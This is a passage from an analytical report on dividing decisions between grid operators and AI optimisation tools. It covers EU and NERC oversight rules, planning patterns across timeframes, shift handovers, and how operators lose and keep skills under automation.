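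Its main weakness is that the operator depends on the machine's summary. "No conflicting traffic" is the software's own finding, and the controller is not supposed to need the details behind it. On a grid, the prediction that a line will carry 94 per cent may rest on a bad forecast or a frozen meter. The details remain available, but an operator who gets used to answering at a high level may stop looking at them. The evidence is also thin. The researchers played back a single scripted scenario in a simulator and did not test whether controllers made better decisions or felt less stress.

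### What European law requires

Someone must be held responsible for a harmful action, whether an operator approves it or a machine carries it out. In the European Union, the AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the start of the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

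It is not always clear whether a particular grid tool counts as a safety component, which either has a safety function or endangers people or property when it fails. AI software that disconnects equipment on its own to protect the grid fits this description well, while a demand forecast that a company uses only to buy electricity does not. GridOptions falls in between because it helps prevent overloads, but other software checks its plans and an operator decides whether to use them.

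The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document that decision. A tool that sorts outage requests influences which problems the operator sees, even though its work may look preparatory. Some tools may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Guidance from the European Commission excludes certain programs that only speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, and this could apply to tools that search for switching actions.

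For systems that do count as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

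The oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so in principle a TSO could use any of the four arrangements.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which here is the TSO. The TSO must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform employees before it introduces the system at work.

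Neither article specifies how much time a person needs for oversight to be effective. A provider could allow ten seconds or ten minutes for a veto, and the Act gives no figure for judging whether that is enough. It also doesn't specify how many systems one operator may oversee at once. The time budget would be one way to fill this gap. A provider could state the minimum time an operator needs, and the TSO could show that its staff have it.

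The duty to stop in a safe state is hard to apply to a grid, which nobody can simply switch off. Stopping a control program usually leaves equipment at its last setting, which may not stay safe for long. During the oscillations of April 2025, operators set a direct-current link to export a constant 1,000 MW to France, which was reasonable at 12:11. At 12:33 the link was still exporting while Spain was running out of generation, and it was the last connection to France to stop. A provider of grid software would have to define a safe state for each function and specify how long it remains safe.

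Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that the Act and the EU's voluntary checklist for trustworthy AI still need adapting to critical systems. Electricity law could provide part of that adaptation. The EU's guideline on system operation already requires TSOs to train and certify the employees who run the grid in real time, though it was written for conventional control room work.

Responsibility after an accident extends well beyond the operator on shift. ENTSO-E's panel did not assign liability for the Iberian blackout, but Bialek reports that in April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator began investigating alleged infringements by the Spanish TSO, Red Eléctrica, and by power companies. An operator's approval of an action would not settle such a case, because the regulator can also ask who set the voltage limits and who left the reactors on manual control.

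### What North American standards require

In North America, NERC's standards are mandatory for the utilities that run the transmission grid. They cover who may give orders more fully than the AI Act does. Under TOP-001, a utility must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Those who receive an instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

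NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and a system operator as an individual in a control centre. Its standard PER-003 requires utilities to staff real-time positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. Software can calculate a redispatch, but it cannot hold a certificate, and under these definitions the order to a power station comes from a person.

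The standards also require a utility to correct any violation of a limit that could bring down the grid over a wide area, and to do so within a set period of at most 30 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators had the same 30 minutes in 2003 but did not know that the period had started. Operators are unlikely to use their formal authority to disconnect customers if they expect to lose their jobs for it, and the task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended protecting them from liability and retaliation when they act under approved guidelines.

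Automatic action is legal too, as long as engineers have examined it beforehand. A remedial action scheme, as NERC uses the term, detects predetermined conditions and responds without an operator. Under PRC-012, the reliability coordinator reviews each scheme before it enters service, and planners evaluate it again at least every five years. This procedure suits a learning system less well than equipment that does the same thing every time, because retraining may change the system's behaviour several times between evaluations. A utility could freeze the software after each review or require a new review for every retraining.

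NERC has also published guidance papers on AI, but they do not bind utilities. The standards do not specify how much an operator must understand about a recommendation before turning it into an instruction, or who has given the command when software sends a new target to a power station after a veto period has run out. The certified operator on shift may have been dealing with another problem and never seen the new target. A utility that uses such a veto period would need to record who authorised the arrangement, which actions it covers and when it expires.

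## How the division changes from day-ahead planning to real time

An operator may have hours to plan for an overload forecast for the next day, but only minutes to deal with a line that has just tripped. Koster and colleagues studied how this difference affects decisions, using two sessions in TenneT's control room where operators explained their reasoning as they worked. Decisions depended strongly on the time available and on how uncertain the forecast was. As real time approaches, the forecast becomes more certain, but the operator has less time to use it.

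### Less uncertainty, less time

Koster's (2025) master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, gives more detail on what appear to be the same sessions, which covered the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next. Koster observed eight operators and spoke with four of them between tasks. The study was exploratory and reports no forecast errors or decision times, so it describes the trade-off without measuring it.

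Operators also have fewer remedies as real time approaches, although the forecast improves. A day ahead, a TSO can still postpone maintenance. Within the day it can arrange redispatch, but this requires lengthy communication with power producers. Close to real time, the only options left may be switching or relieving an overload by giving up backup capacity, in which case the next failure could cause another overload. Alliander (2026), a Dutch distribution company, describes a similar sequence, from congestion management on the day-ahead and intraday markets to emergency curtailment in real time.

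The best time to commit to a plan lies somewhere in between. Koster suggests that the operator and AI could make most of their joint decisions one to four hours ahead, and considers this period underexplored. Forecasts at TenneT were updated only every one to three hours, so an operator deciding two hours ahead might be using a forecast that was already out of date.

Koster and colleagues propose three patterns of cooperation for how operators might use a future version of GridOptions: one for the day ahead, one for planning within the day, and one for real time. They report no trial of these patterns with operators. The AI in the patterns is an optimisation program. Each step has a level from the Joint Control Framework, whose levels range from physical detail (1) to frames (6).

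### A day ahead: exploring scenarios

In this pattern, the software shows four forecasts for the next day. All of them contain congestion, but its severity and location depend on the weather.

1. The operator notices the differences between the forecasts and decides to plan for separate weather scenarios (level 6). The operator asks for a study of two forecasts that diverge, and the AI searches for plans for each.
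2. The operator sees that the two searches have produced different solutions and decides to look for a plan that works in both scenarios (level 5). On the operator's instruction, the AI tests the plans from each scenario against the other.
3. The operator finds that some plans help in both cases, but decides that further actions are needed to make them effective enough (level 4). The operator fixes part of the configuration, and the AI searches again.
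4. The operator judges the resulting plan to be robust and decides to wait and monitor it (level 5).

The operator ends up with a plan but has not changed the grid, which makes sense because the forecast will change several times before the congestion occurs. The operator has tested the plan on only two of the four forecasts, so it may not work if the weather follows one of the others. An operator who later sees the plan described as robust would need to know this.

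### Within the day: a staggered plan

A staggered plan, a series of actions that operators can carry out one after another if congestion grows, can be more useful than a single best plan. In a hypothetical case, a line is forecast to be overloaded by 20 to 60 MW at 15:00. Splitting one substation would remove 30 MW, and splitting a second would remove another 35 MW. The operator could prepare both actions, carry out the first, and keep the second in reserve in case a later forecast shows an overload of more than 30 MW.

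The proposed sequence has two rounds of searching:

1. The software warns of congestion. The operator reads the warning and decides to prepare a staggered plan (level 5).
2. The operator sees that one substation configuration appears in most of the effective plans. It is a good starting point, but the operator wants to balance the reduction in congestion against the complexity of the plan (level 4). The operator fixes this configuration, and the AI searches for the best setting of a second substation and makes a recommendation.
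3. The operator sees that some congestion remains, adopts the most effective plan so far, and decides to target the rest (level 4). With both substations fixed, the AI searches again and shows results for two scenarios.
4. The operator decides that the combined actions cover the uncertainty and adopts them (level 5). The operator then sets the software to repeat the calculations with each new forecast and to give a warning if the congestion exceeds what the plan can handle.

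From then on, the AI monitors the plan. The operator can turn to other work, but depends on the warning to know when the plan needs attention.

### In real time: remedying an outage

The real-time pattern begins when a grid element fails unexpectedly. The AI detects the outage and a severe violation of the safety limits, and signals that action is urgent. The operator reads the notification and decides to act immediately (level 4).

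The operator then looks at the existing plans, which come from N-1 calculations. Because one element is already out of service, the operator decides to run a quick N-2 check with the latest data to see what a further loss would do (level 2). To save time, the operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes. The AI runs the search and shows the options with their trade-offs. The operator compares them and chooses a plan that removes the congestion even after a second loss (level 4).

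In the time budget for a slow overload, a five-minute study left only three minutes, so the operator would not have time for a second full search. This pattern also goes beyond the existing tool, GridOptions, which Viebahn and colleagues designed for day-ahead and intraday planning.

Computing speed can be a limit even further from real time. DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that one European intraday security analysis took longer than its required time resolution, so it was less useful to operators. TenneT's new platform, ReFlow, runs standard security calculations at least ten times faster. The pattern depends on such improvements, although this one does not show that a topology search would finish in five minutes.

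The published sequence ends when the operator chooses a plan, so it leaves out the telephone calls, the check for crews at the substation, and the switching itself. All seven operator actions in the three patterns are instructions to the software, so the patterns describe how people and AI might choose a plan together but not how the control room would carry it out.

### Where the higher-level decisions fall

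The table lists the operator's decisions in order.

| Timeframe | Decisions | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | Plan by scenario; look for a plan that fits both; add further actions; wait and monitor | 6, 5, 4, 5 |
| Within the day | Prepare a staggered plan; balance effect and complexity; target the remaining congestion; adopt the set | 5, 4, 4, 5 |
| Real time | Act now; check with the latest data; choose a plan | 4, 2, 4 |

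Ten of the 11 decisions count as higher-level reasoning (level 4 or above), and eight of those ten come before the event. All five decisions about goals or frames come before the event. In real time the operator still weighs values, for example when comparing options, but takes the goal and the type of situation as given.

These counts describe a design, and the designers assigned the levels themselves. In Koster's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the patterns, the third day-ahead decision is at level 5 instead of 4. The difference between day-ahead and intraday work is therefore too small to rely on. The absence of goals and frames in real time is clearer, but it partly reflects the choice of scenario, because an operator has little reason to wonder what kind of problem it is when a known element has failed.

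During the sessions at TenneT, the load on one connection rose to 110 per cent of its limit. The operator opened the forecast, found no sign of congestion, and concluded that the models had missed the overload. When the load reached 120 per cent, the operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was sufficient, and redispatch would have taken too long. The operator then went outside the usual sequence of remedies and isolated part of the grid, which removed the overload but sacrificed N-1 security.

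With this temporary fix in place, the operator arranged redispatch with two producers to deal with a 50 MW surplus. The operator also traced the cause to a facility that had declared it would produce nothing but was producing 70 MW.

This operator had to reconsider what kind of situation this was while the connection was overloaded. Planning ahead can reduce the need for such reasoning in real time but cannot remove it, because some events appear in no forecast. A real-time screen that offered only a fast search would not have helped this operator find the cause. Koster suggests that AI could continuously compare forecasts with measurements. This check could have flagged the 70 MW discrepancy before the operator had to search several systems for it.

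For events that were forecast, real-time oversight depends heavily on the earlier work. An operator with five minutes can check whether a plan removes the overload, but has little time to consider whether its goal is right or whether the earlier operator ignored an important scenario.

### Handing the reasoning to the next shift

The person who made the plan may have gone home by the time the congestion occurs. With eight-hour shifts, a plan begun 24 hours ahead passes through three handovers.

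Koster observed that TenneT's operators treat each problem as an open case and follow it until they resolve it. They keep track of these cases mostly in their heads and sometimes on notepads. This works well for an operator who has followed the case from the start, but the next operator gets only what a colleague remembers to mention or writes down.

Koster suggests, as future work, that a planning tool could log plans, decisions and interactions, and use them to brief colleagues at the end of a shift. The thesis does not design or test a handover. An automatic log would also miss reasons that never passed through the software.

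Suppose the evening operator prepares a split at substation A and rejects a simpler one at substation B because a crew will be working there until noon. The log records only that the operator chose A. At 10:00 the forecast worsens, and the morning operator sees that B would now be more effective. Without knowing why the evening operator rejected B, the morning operator may waste time investigating it or prepare to switch equipment where people are working. If the crew has finished early, the objection no longer applies, but the morning operator can only know this if the log includes the reason.

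A useful handover would therefore include the forecasts the operator used to test the plan, the options the operator rejected and why, and the conditions under which the plan should be dropped. Writing this down takes a few minutes per plan and is easiest when the operator makes the decision. In these patterns, there is usually still time to do it then.

### The AI makes no decisions on the chart

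Koster and colleagues' notation allows for AI decision points, but none of the patterns contains one. The AI perceives, calculates, presents and suggests, while the operator makes all 11 decisions. By contrast, Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, describes a tool that decides how much control energy (the reserve power that keeps the grid in balance) is needed and activates it automatically.

As with GridOptions today, the AI still shapes the choice through its search, and in the intraday pattern it also recommends a plan. While monitoring a plan, it has to determine when the plan has become ineffective enough to alert the operator. The chart records this as an action at level 4, although it could just as well be called a decision about values. The operator may have set the warning limit, but the software applies it without anyone watching. Counting decision points therefore shows who formally decides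 but can understate the AI's influence.

The lead engineer for the optimisation tool questioned whether operators need this much control, and thought the optimisation should ideally run by itself once someone has set the right constraints. This is a reasonable objection to the intraday pattern, where the operator fixes one substation, searches, fixes another and searches again. A better program might do this without help, but someone would first have to express as numbers how much complexity is acceptable and how much uncertainty to cover. Koster prefers to keep operators involved as evaluators. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches, so it is unclear whether the extra rounds produce better plans or mainly help the operator understand them.

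### What the interface would need

Koster and colleagues identify four needs for an interface that supports all three patterns.

Operators have to be able to request an optimisation search and restrict it. In Koster's mock-up, they can select a region or substation, choose an existing plan as the starting point, and set a maximum running time. They see an estimate of the running time before they start the calculation. The prototype by Gardner and colleagues offers similar control, which suggests that this need is not specific to TenneT.

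Each request gives the operator more results to keep track of. The day-ahead pattern involves two initial searches, a cross-check and a further search, so an operator who did this for three congestion events would have 12 sets of results. The mock-up arranges them in a chart of linked bars that shows which search started from which. A control-room researcher who reviewed the thesis version found this part confusing and said it emphasised something not directly relevant to the decision.

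The operator needs to know when a new forecast makes an adopted plan inadequate. The thesis version has a timeline that the operator can move back and forth to see how the forecast has changed and how each plan would have performed. For example, two plans may both solve the problem at first, but one may stop working as the congestion develops. The lead engineer compared using the timeline to watching rain clouds move on a weather radar.

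**Continuity across timeframes.** The mock-up places everything on one timeline, from the present to 48 hours ahead. As time passes, forecast congestion moves towards the present, and the operator's pinned plans stay aligned with it. The operator does not have to switch tools when a day-ahead problem becomes an intraday one.

The lead engineer and the control-room researcher reviewed the thesis design in two one-hour online sessions, and both considered it feasible and relevant. Staff shortages and the demands of the job made it impractical to involve operators. The reviewers could assess whether TenneT could build the interface, but not whether an operator dealing with an overloaded line and phone calls would have time to restrict a search. The user experience evaluation by Viebahn et al. (2025) covers the existing GridOptions tool, not this design.

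## How operators lose skills, and what preserves them

Operators who reject a tool's plan, or take over when the tool stops, may need skills they have not used for months because the tool normally does the work. The best-known account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). It is mainly about industrial process plants, but it opens with a remark that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise and adjust them.

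### Bainbridge's argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Designers automate the work they can specify, which is mostly routine. Operators keep the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automation and take over if it fails.
2. Routine work maintains skill. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
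3. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal work.

Automation therefore leaves operators with the hardest cases and removes the practice that would have prepared them. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

For example, suppose 30 operators share 300 congestion cases a year, so each of them devises ten remedies. If a tool then handles 270 of the cases, each operator devises one remedy a year, and it is for a case the tool could not solve.

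The second premise is plausible, but the paper offers few measurements to support it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant's output smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. These studies show the benefit of skill but not how quickly it fades, because they did not test the same people before and after a period without practice.

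The argument also applies less when the automation leaves operators more work. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. Skill loss is therefore a greater problem with a tool that works well for months than with one that operators have to correct every day.

A TSO would not avoid the problem by asking operators only to monitor the tool and call someone more experienced when it fails, because the experienced colleague will be out of practice too. Monitoring also requires skill. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decision seems acceptable, and even that requires some idea of what a good decision would look like.

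### Three kinds of loss

Deskilling covers several kinds of loss, which affect different people and need different remedies. The table matches each loss to the levels of cognitive control it mainly affects. The matches follow from the definitions of the levels, not from measurements.

| Loss | Who is affected | Levels mainly affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay of a practised skill | Experienced operators who leave the work to a tool | Generic plan, implementation | Devising a substation split takes 20 minutes instead of five |
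| Fading knowledge of the particular grid | Anyone who stops working with part of the grid | Physical, implementation | The operator forgets that one breaker tends to stick in frost |
| Skill never acquired | Newcomers | Generic plan at first, then the higher levels | The operator can choose between plans but has never made one |

An operator whose skill has decayed still knows what a good plan looks like and may need only a few practice cases to recover speed. Knowledge of a particular grid is harder to restore because the grid changes. Someone who has not planned work in a region for two years may remember perfectly how it was but not know how it has changed, and practice on an invented network would not teach them.

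Skill loss is most serious among new operators. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A TSO could introduce a tool, see no decline for ten years, and discover the loss only when its older operators retire. Trials with experienced operators would not reveal the problem either.

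Skill loss can spread to the higher levels because people learn to recognise situations by working through them. The TenneT operator who dealt with an unforecast overload eventually traced it to undeclared generation. A colleague who had only selected remedies for forecast congestion might not have looked for such a cause.

Clear displays could add to the problem. Bainbridge cites memory research suggesting that people remember information better if they have had to work out what it means. She therefore wonders how much operators will learn about a process from a display so clear that they hardly have to think. She was speculating about the screens of 1983, but the same concern applies equally to a tool that summarises a hundred alarms in one sentence.

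### Why judging a plan may need practice in making one

People can often judge things they could not make, and software can check much of a switching plan. An operator who has never devised a plan can still use a load flow calculation to check whether one removes an overload. But the calculation will not catch errors and omissions it shares with the tool that proposed the plan.

Suppose a tool predicts that splitting a substation will take 60 MW off a line. An operator who has planned many such splits there expects about 20 MW, so the figure looks wrong. The error comes from the grid model, which has one breaker in the wrong position. Load flow software using the same model would have given the same 60 MW. The operator noticed the error only because they could compare the figure with what they had learned from earlier planning.

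Practice also helps an operator notice what is missing from the tool's shortlist of plans. Someone who has often relieved the same line by switching at a neighbouring substation will ask why that option is not listed. A newcomer can compare the listed plans but has no reason to think of another.

Engineers in today's grid control rooms get this practice, as Mussi and colleagues describe, by exploring possible remedies by hand, testing them in simulations, and relying on experience to narrow the search. An assistant that recommended actions would take over much of that exploration. Bainbridge argued that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves, and that they respond more slowly than if they had worked out the sequence of actions on their own.

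An operator who approves a plan needs enough practice to form a rough expectation of it and to know which facts could overturn that expectation. The operator does not need to be able to produce an equally good plan, since an optimisation program will usually find better plans than a person can. How much practice is enough is an open question, and the amount probably varies with how often the grid changes.

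### What grid operators report

Grid operators and other specialists do worry about losing skills, but the studies that asked them are small and did not test anyone's skill.

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports on a questionnaire of 15 Nordic grid operators, who saw automation as essential in a more volatile power system but raised concerns about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Svensson's thesis gives more detail on what appears to be the same questionnaire. Twelve of the 15 operators expected more automated support tools to make their work more efficient, and nine were optimistic about such tools.

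The concern about deskilling appears in written comments, and no published figure shows how many respondents shared it. One power system analyst asked whether staff would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh" or forget how to work without automation. Another respondent expected that operators would learn bug fixing and the details of algorithms, but doubted that they wanted those skills. The response rate is unknown because a contact person at each TSO distributed the questionnaire and the TSOs do not disclose how many operators they employ. People with strong views about their tools may have been more likely to answer.

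*Navigating the Future Control Room* (Svensson, Osvalder and Borell, 2024) reports the same research group's earlier interviews with 16 specialists about future control rooms. Eleven thought more automation could turn operators into observers, and six were concerned about preserving skills and knowledge. Only three of the 16 came from TSOs, while 11 worked in nuclear power, where control rooms have changed much less. Some of the nuclear specialists pointed out that most of their operators had started as technicians in the plant. They wondered how future operators would gain the same knowledge of the plant if their job became monitoring IT systems.

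Many American grid operators come from line crews and substations, so they already know the physical equipment when they reach the control room. A utility that began recruiting mainly for computing skills would lose this source of knowledge even if its tools stayed the same. Operators learn much of the rest on the job, by making real decisions. A TSO specialist in Svensson's thesis expected separate training to become more important if a computer made those decisions.

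In *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses*, Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen (2022) asked 20 control room operators in the United States about weaknesses that might contribute to human error. The operators reported inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue as the most common during a shift. These conditions make the remedies for deskilling harder to apply, because the people who most need practice work in rooms where workload is already high. A tool that reduces the workload may also take away the practice. Inexperience is not itself evidence of deskilling, since every new operator is inexperienced with or without AI.

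These studies therefore show that people in the industry expect a loss, not that one has occurred. To measure any loss, a TSO could have operators solve a set of congestion cases before the tool is introduced and a comparable set a year later, both without the tool. It would also need results from a similar control room that does not use the tool, because changes in the grid could make the second set harder for everyone.

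### Measured evidence from medicine and aviation

Some measurements of this kind come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can point out growths in the picture. Two groups of researchers have tested whether doctors who had used such software found fewer growths when they worked without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 doctors who performed them were experienced. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by 6 percentage points.

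A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Polish study, experienced doctors | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors | Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors |
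|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Using AI | Not compared | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The Polish result could have other causes. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the two periods fell in different seasons. The patients may also have differed. For instance, doctors might have used AI for the patients most likely to have growths, which would have lowered the detection rate in the remaining examinations without any loss of skill. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several factors, but they could adjust only for factors they had recorded.

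The Norwegian trial compared each doctor's results across phases, but the phases always came in the same order, and patients in the last phase more often had symptoms. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The apparent improvement in this group, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, who contributed unequal numbers of examinations to each phase.

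The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). In Norway, they were 0.93 times the earlier odds (0.76 to 1.12). A true value of 0.8, equivalent to a fall in the detection rate from about 28 to 24 per cent, would fit both intervals. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian trial makes a large loss less likely without ruling out a moderate one.

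Pedersen and colleagues had expected doctors in the trial to find more polyps with AI and to keep doing so after it was removed. The less experienced doctors did improve while they used it, but the researchers found no lasting gain. Good results with a tool therefore do not show that a person is learning from it. Even these less experienced doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it did not test people who learn the job with AI from the start.

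Bainbridge cites a 1981 study in which pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. During emergencies, the autopilot may have freed them to think. These reports concern planning during a flight, not lasting loss of skill, but they suggest that automation can reduce thinking in some situations and allow more of it in others.

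The medical findings do not transfer directly to grids. Doctors using the AI still steer the camera and look at every picture, so they continue to practise much of the skill. An operator who receives a shortlist of remedies from a tool may stop searching for them altogether. The medical studies also cover months, while a control room may keep a tool for decades. Both differences suggest that grid operators could lose more skill than doctors, though finding a remedy for congestion also involves reasoning, which may fade more slowly than visual detection.

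### Simulator drills

NERC-certified operators already train on simulators, and drills are the obvious way to practise rare events. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to learn how a process basically behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. To learn to recognise faults from changes over time, they need a simulator that displays those changes, because a still picture of the control panel would not show them.

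No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends training general strategies, using unlikely events known to the trainer but not the trainee. In a grid drill, the trainer could freeze a meter without telling the operator, then ask them to fix the overload it appears to show. The operator would practise both switching and questioning the data.

The training setting may matter too. One respondent to the Nordic questionnaire wanted the training room to have the same layout as the control room. Training in grid-specific knowledge would also require the simulated network to match the real one, so staff would have to keep updating it as the grid changes.

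Training can worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Bainbridge called this kind of outcome an irony, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply her idea to the human factors field's own reliance on training, procedures and design. Bainbridge gave the example of operators who are trained to follow instructions and then expected to provide the intelligence that the instructions lack. A drill that rewards operators for completing a checklist could have this effect.

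### Working without the tool

Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Grid operators could do this safely in next-day planning. They would devise a remedy without the tool, and the usual software would check it before anyone used it.

In the earlier example, the tool left each of 30 operators with one case a year. If the TSO reserved 60 of the tool's 270 cases for unaided work, each operator would have three. The reserved cases should include ordinary ones, since these let operators see how their plans normally turn out. Unaided work would take more planning time, and could also require more redispatch if the operator's plan is worse than the tool's. Running the tool afterwards would show how much more redispatch was needed and what the operator had missed.

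The Polish study is a reason not to assume this works. In the three months after AI was introduced, the 19 doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without it, about 34 each, and the detection rate still fell. If the fall was a loss of skill, regular unaided work did not prevent it. The Norwegian doctors kept their detection rate, but they used the AI for a continuous period, so their trial did not test a mixed schedule.

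Operators sometimes arrange their own practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skills and want to know that they can take over. A TSO that openly schedules manual work can at least choose when operators practise.

### Planning before seeing the AI's plan

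A TSO can also keep the tool in every case but delay its answer until the operator has written down a plan. The operator then compares the plan with the tool's answer. This way, operators practise devising remedies and have an independent basis for judging the tool.

The plan need not be complete. The operator could name the substation they would switch and estimate how much the line's loading would fall. This might take three minutes, which is acceptable in day-ahead work but would use up all the time left in a real-time case with a three-minute margin. The comparison afterwards is as important as the attempt, because people learn from feedback. Mussi and colleagues propose AI that gives people evidence for or against their own hypotheses and lets them experiment safely, which would suit this exercise.

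Planning first may hurt performance. Radiologists who judged images before seeing AI advice relied on it too little. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Neither result concerns skill, so planning first might preserve it while making some decisions slower or worse. Using the exercise only for a sample of next-day cases would limit these drawbacks.

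### PNNL's critical-thinking course

PNNL is developing a 12-hour course for grid operators that teaches reasoning rather than particular procedures. The course, described in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026), takes place in the laboratory's simulated control room and begins with a refresher and an unguided simulator exercise. Operators then get an introduction to critical thinking and learn, through lectures, simulator exercises and debriefings, to assess a situation, draw conclusions and decide what to do. The course ends with a case study for several operators.

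The trainers plan to assess whether operators identify the relevant information after an event, draw the right conclusion from it, and recognise the assumptions behind that conclusion. They will also record the order in which operators open their displays. These measures could show whether operators have learned the techniques, but Fallon's April 2026 presentation gives no results. Any improvement between the first exercise and the final case study may come partly from operators getting used to the simulator. A test six months later would better show whether the skill lasts.

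The course grew out of earlier simulator training with four utilities, in which a trainer rated operators' situation awareness. The researchers found that awareness alone did not capture how operators thought, because operators moved quickly from understanding the situation to planning what to do. A course that includes choosing an action therefore seems better suited to their work. But it will not restore knowledge of a particular grid, and training a control room's 30 operators would take 360 hours of staff time.

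PNNL also describes training in AI literacy. In one version, operators study examples from a tool's training data, sort the cases it classified correctly from those it got wrong, and note how they differ. This could help them predict when the tool will fail, but it doesn't give them practice in doing the tool's task themselves.

### Which skills a TSO can give up

Preserving every skill would be wasteful. Nobody expects operators to calculate thousands of contingencies by hand, and practising it would take time from something useful. One respondent to the Nordic questionnaire called manual operation "a thing of the past", from a time when power flows were predictable. Another said that operators could not repeat their current manual tasks every 15 minutes, as the new market periods would require.

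A TSO can safely give up a skill if operators would need it neither when the tool fails and no backup is ready in time, nor when they have to judge whether the tool is right. The table applies this test to five skills.

| Skill | Needed if the tool fails? | Needed to judge the tool? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating every contingency by hand | No, nobody could finish in time | No | Give up |
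| Disconnecting a faulty line within a fraction of a second | No, only another relay is fast enough | No | Give up |
| Estimating the flow on a line after one loss | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Activating reserves by telephone | Yes, if the automated market stops | No | Keep through drills |
| Devising a switching plan | Yes | Yes | Keep through regular work |

Bainbridge's discussion of fast failures supports the second row. She argues that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. Keeping a person in reserve for such a failure would only appear to make the process safer. If engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

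The test depends on knowing how the tool can fail, and a TSO may be wrong about this. For example, a backup computer does not protect against a fault in software that both computers run. Some skills also support others. Operators might not need to work out flows on paper, but those who have never done so may be worse at making the quick estimates that help them spot a wrong figure. A TSO that is unsure could have a few volunteers stop practising a skill and test them after six months, before dropping it for everyone.

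Not every operator has to keep every skill. If one person on each shift can devise a complicated switching plan, the others may need only enough practice to recognise when to ask that person for help. This works only if the roster always includes such a person, even at night and during holidays.

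## Checking the division by recording each step of the interaction

To know which skills operators still exercise, a TSO has to know what they do once a tool is in use, and job descriptions are a poor guide to that. Analysts model the grid to establish what work there is to divide, and they record people using the tool to see whether the operator or the tool does each part.

### Work domain analysis: from purpose to breaker

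Work domain analysis describes a system's purposes, its parts, and how the parts serve those purposes. It starts with the system rather than the people who operate it. Hoff and Hauser (2008), in *Applying a Cognitive Engineering Approach to Interface Design of Energy Management Systems*, explain why with Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach. The ant's path is complicated because the beach is, so anyone who wants to understand the path should map the beach first. Grid operators' work is similarly shaped by voltage and frequency limits, lines out of service, and legal rules. Operators' ideas of the grid can be wrong, and a designer who started from them would probably build the same errors into the display.

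The analysis arranges the system in levels, usually five. For any item, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means of achieving it. The table shows an illustrative chain for one substation, where a coupler joins the two busbars. The top row comes from *Human Factors of Electric Transmission, Past, Present, & Future* (Hilliard, 2018), which sums up the job as matching supply and demand, and configuring the network securely while allowing maintenance.

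| Level | At the substation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the network secure while allowing maintenance |
| Measure of success | No line above its limit after any single loss |
| General function | Steer power away from the northern line |
| Physical function | Separate the two busbars |
| Physical object | The coupler, now open |

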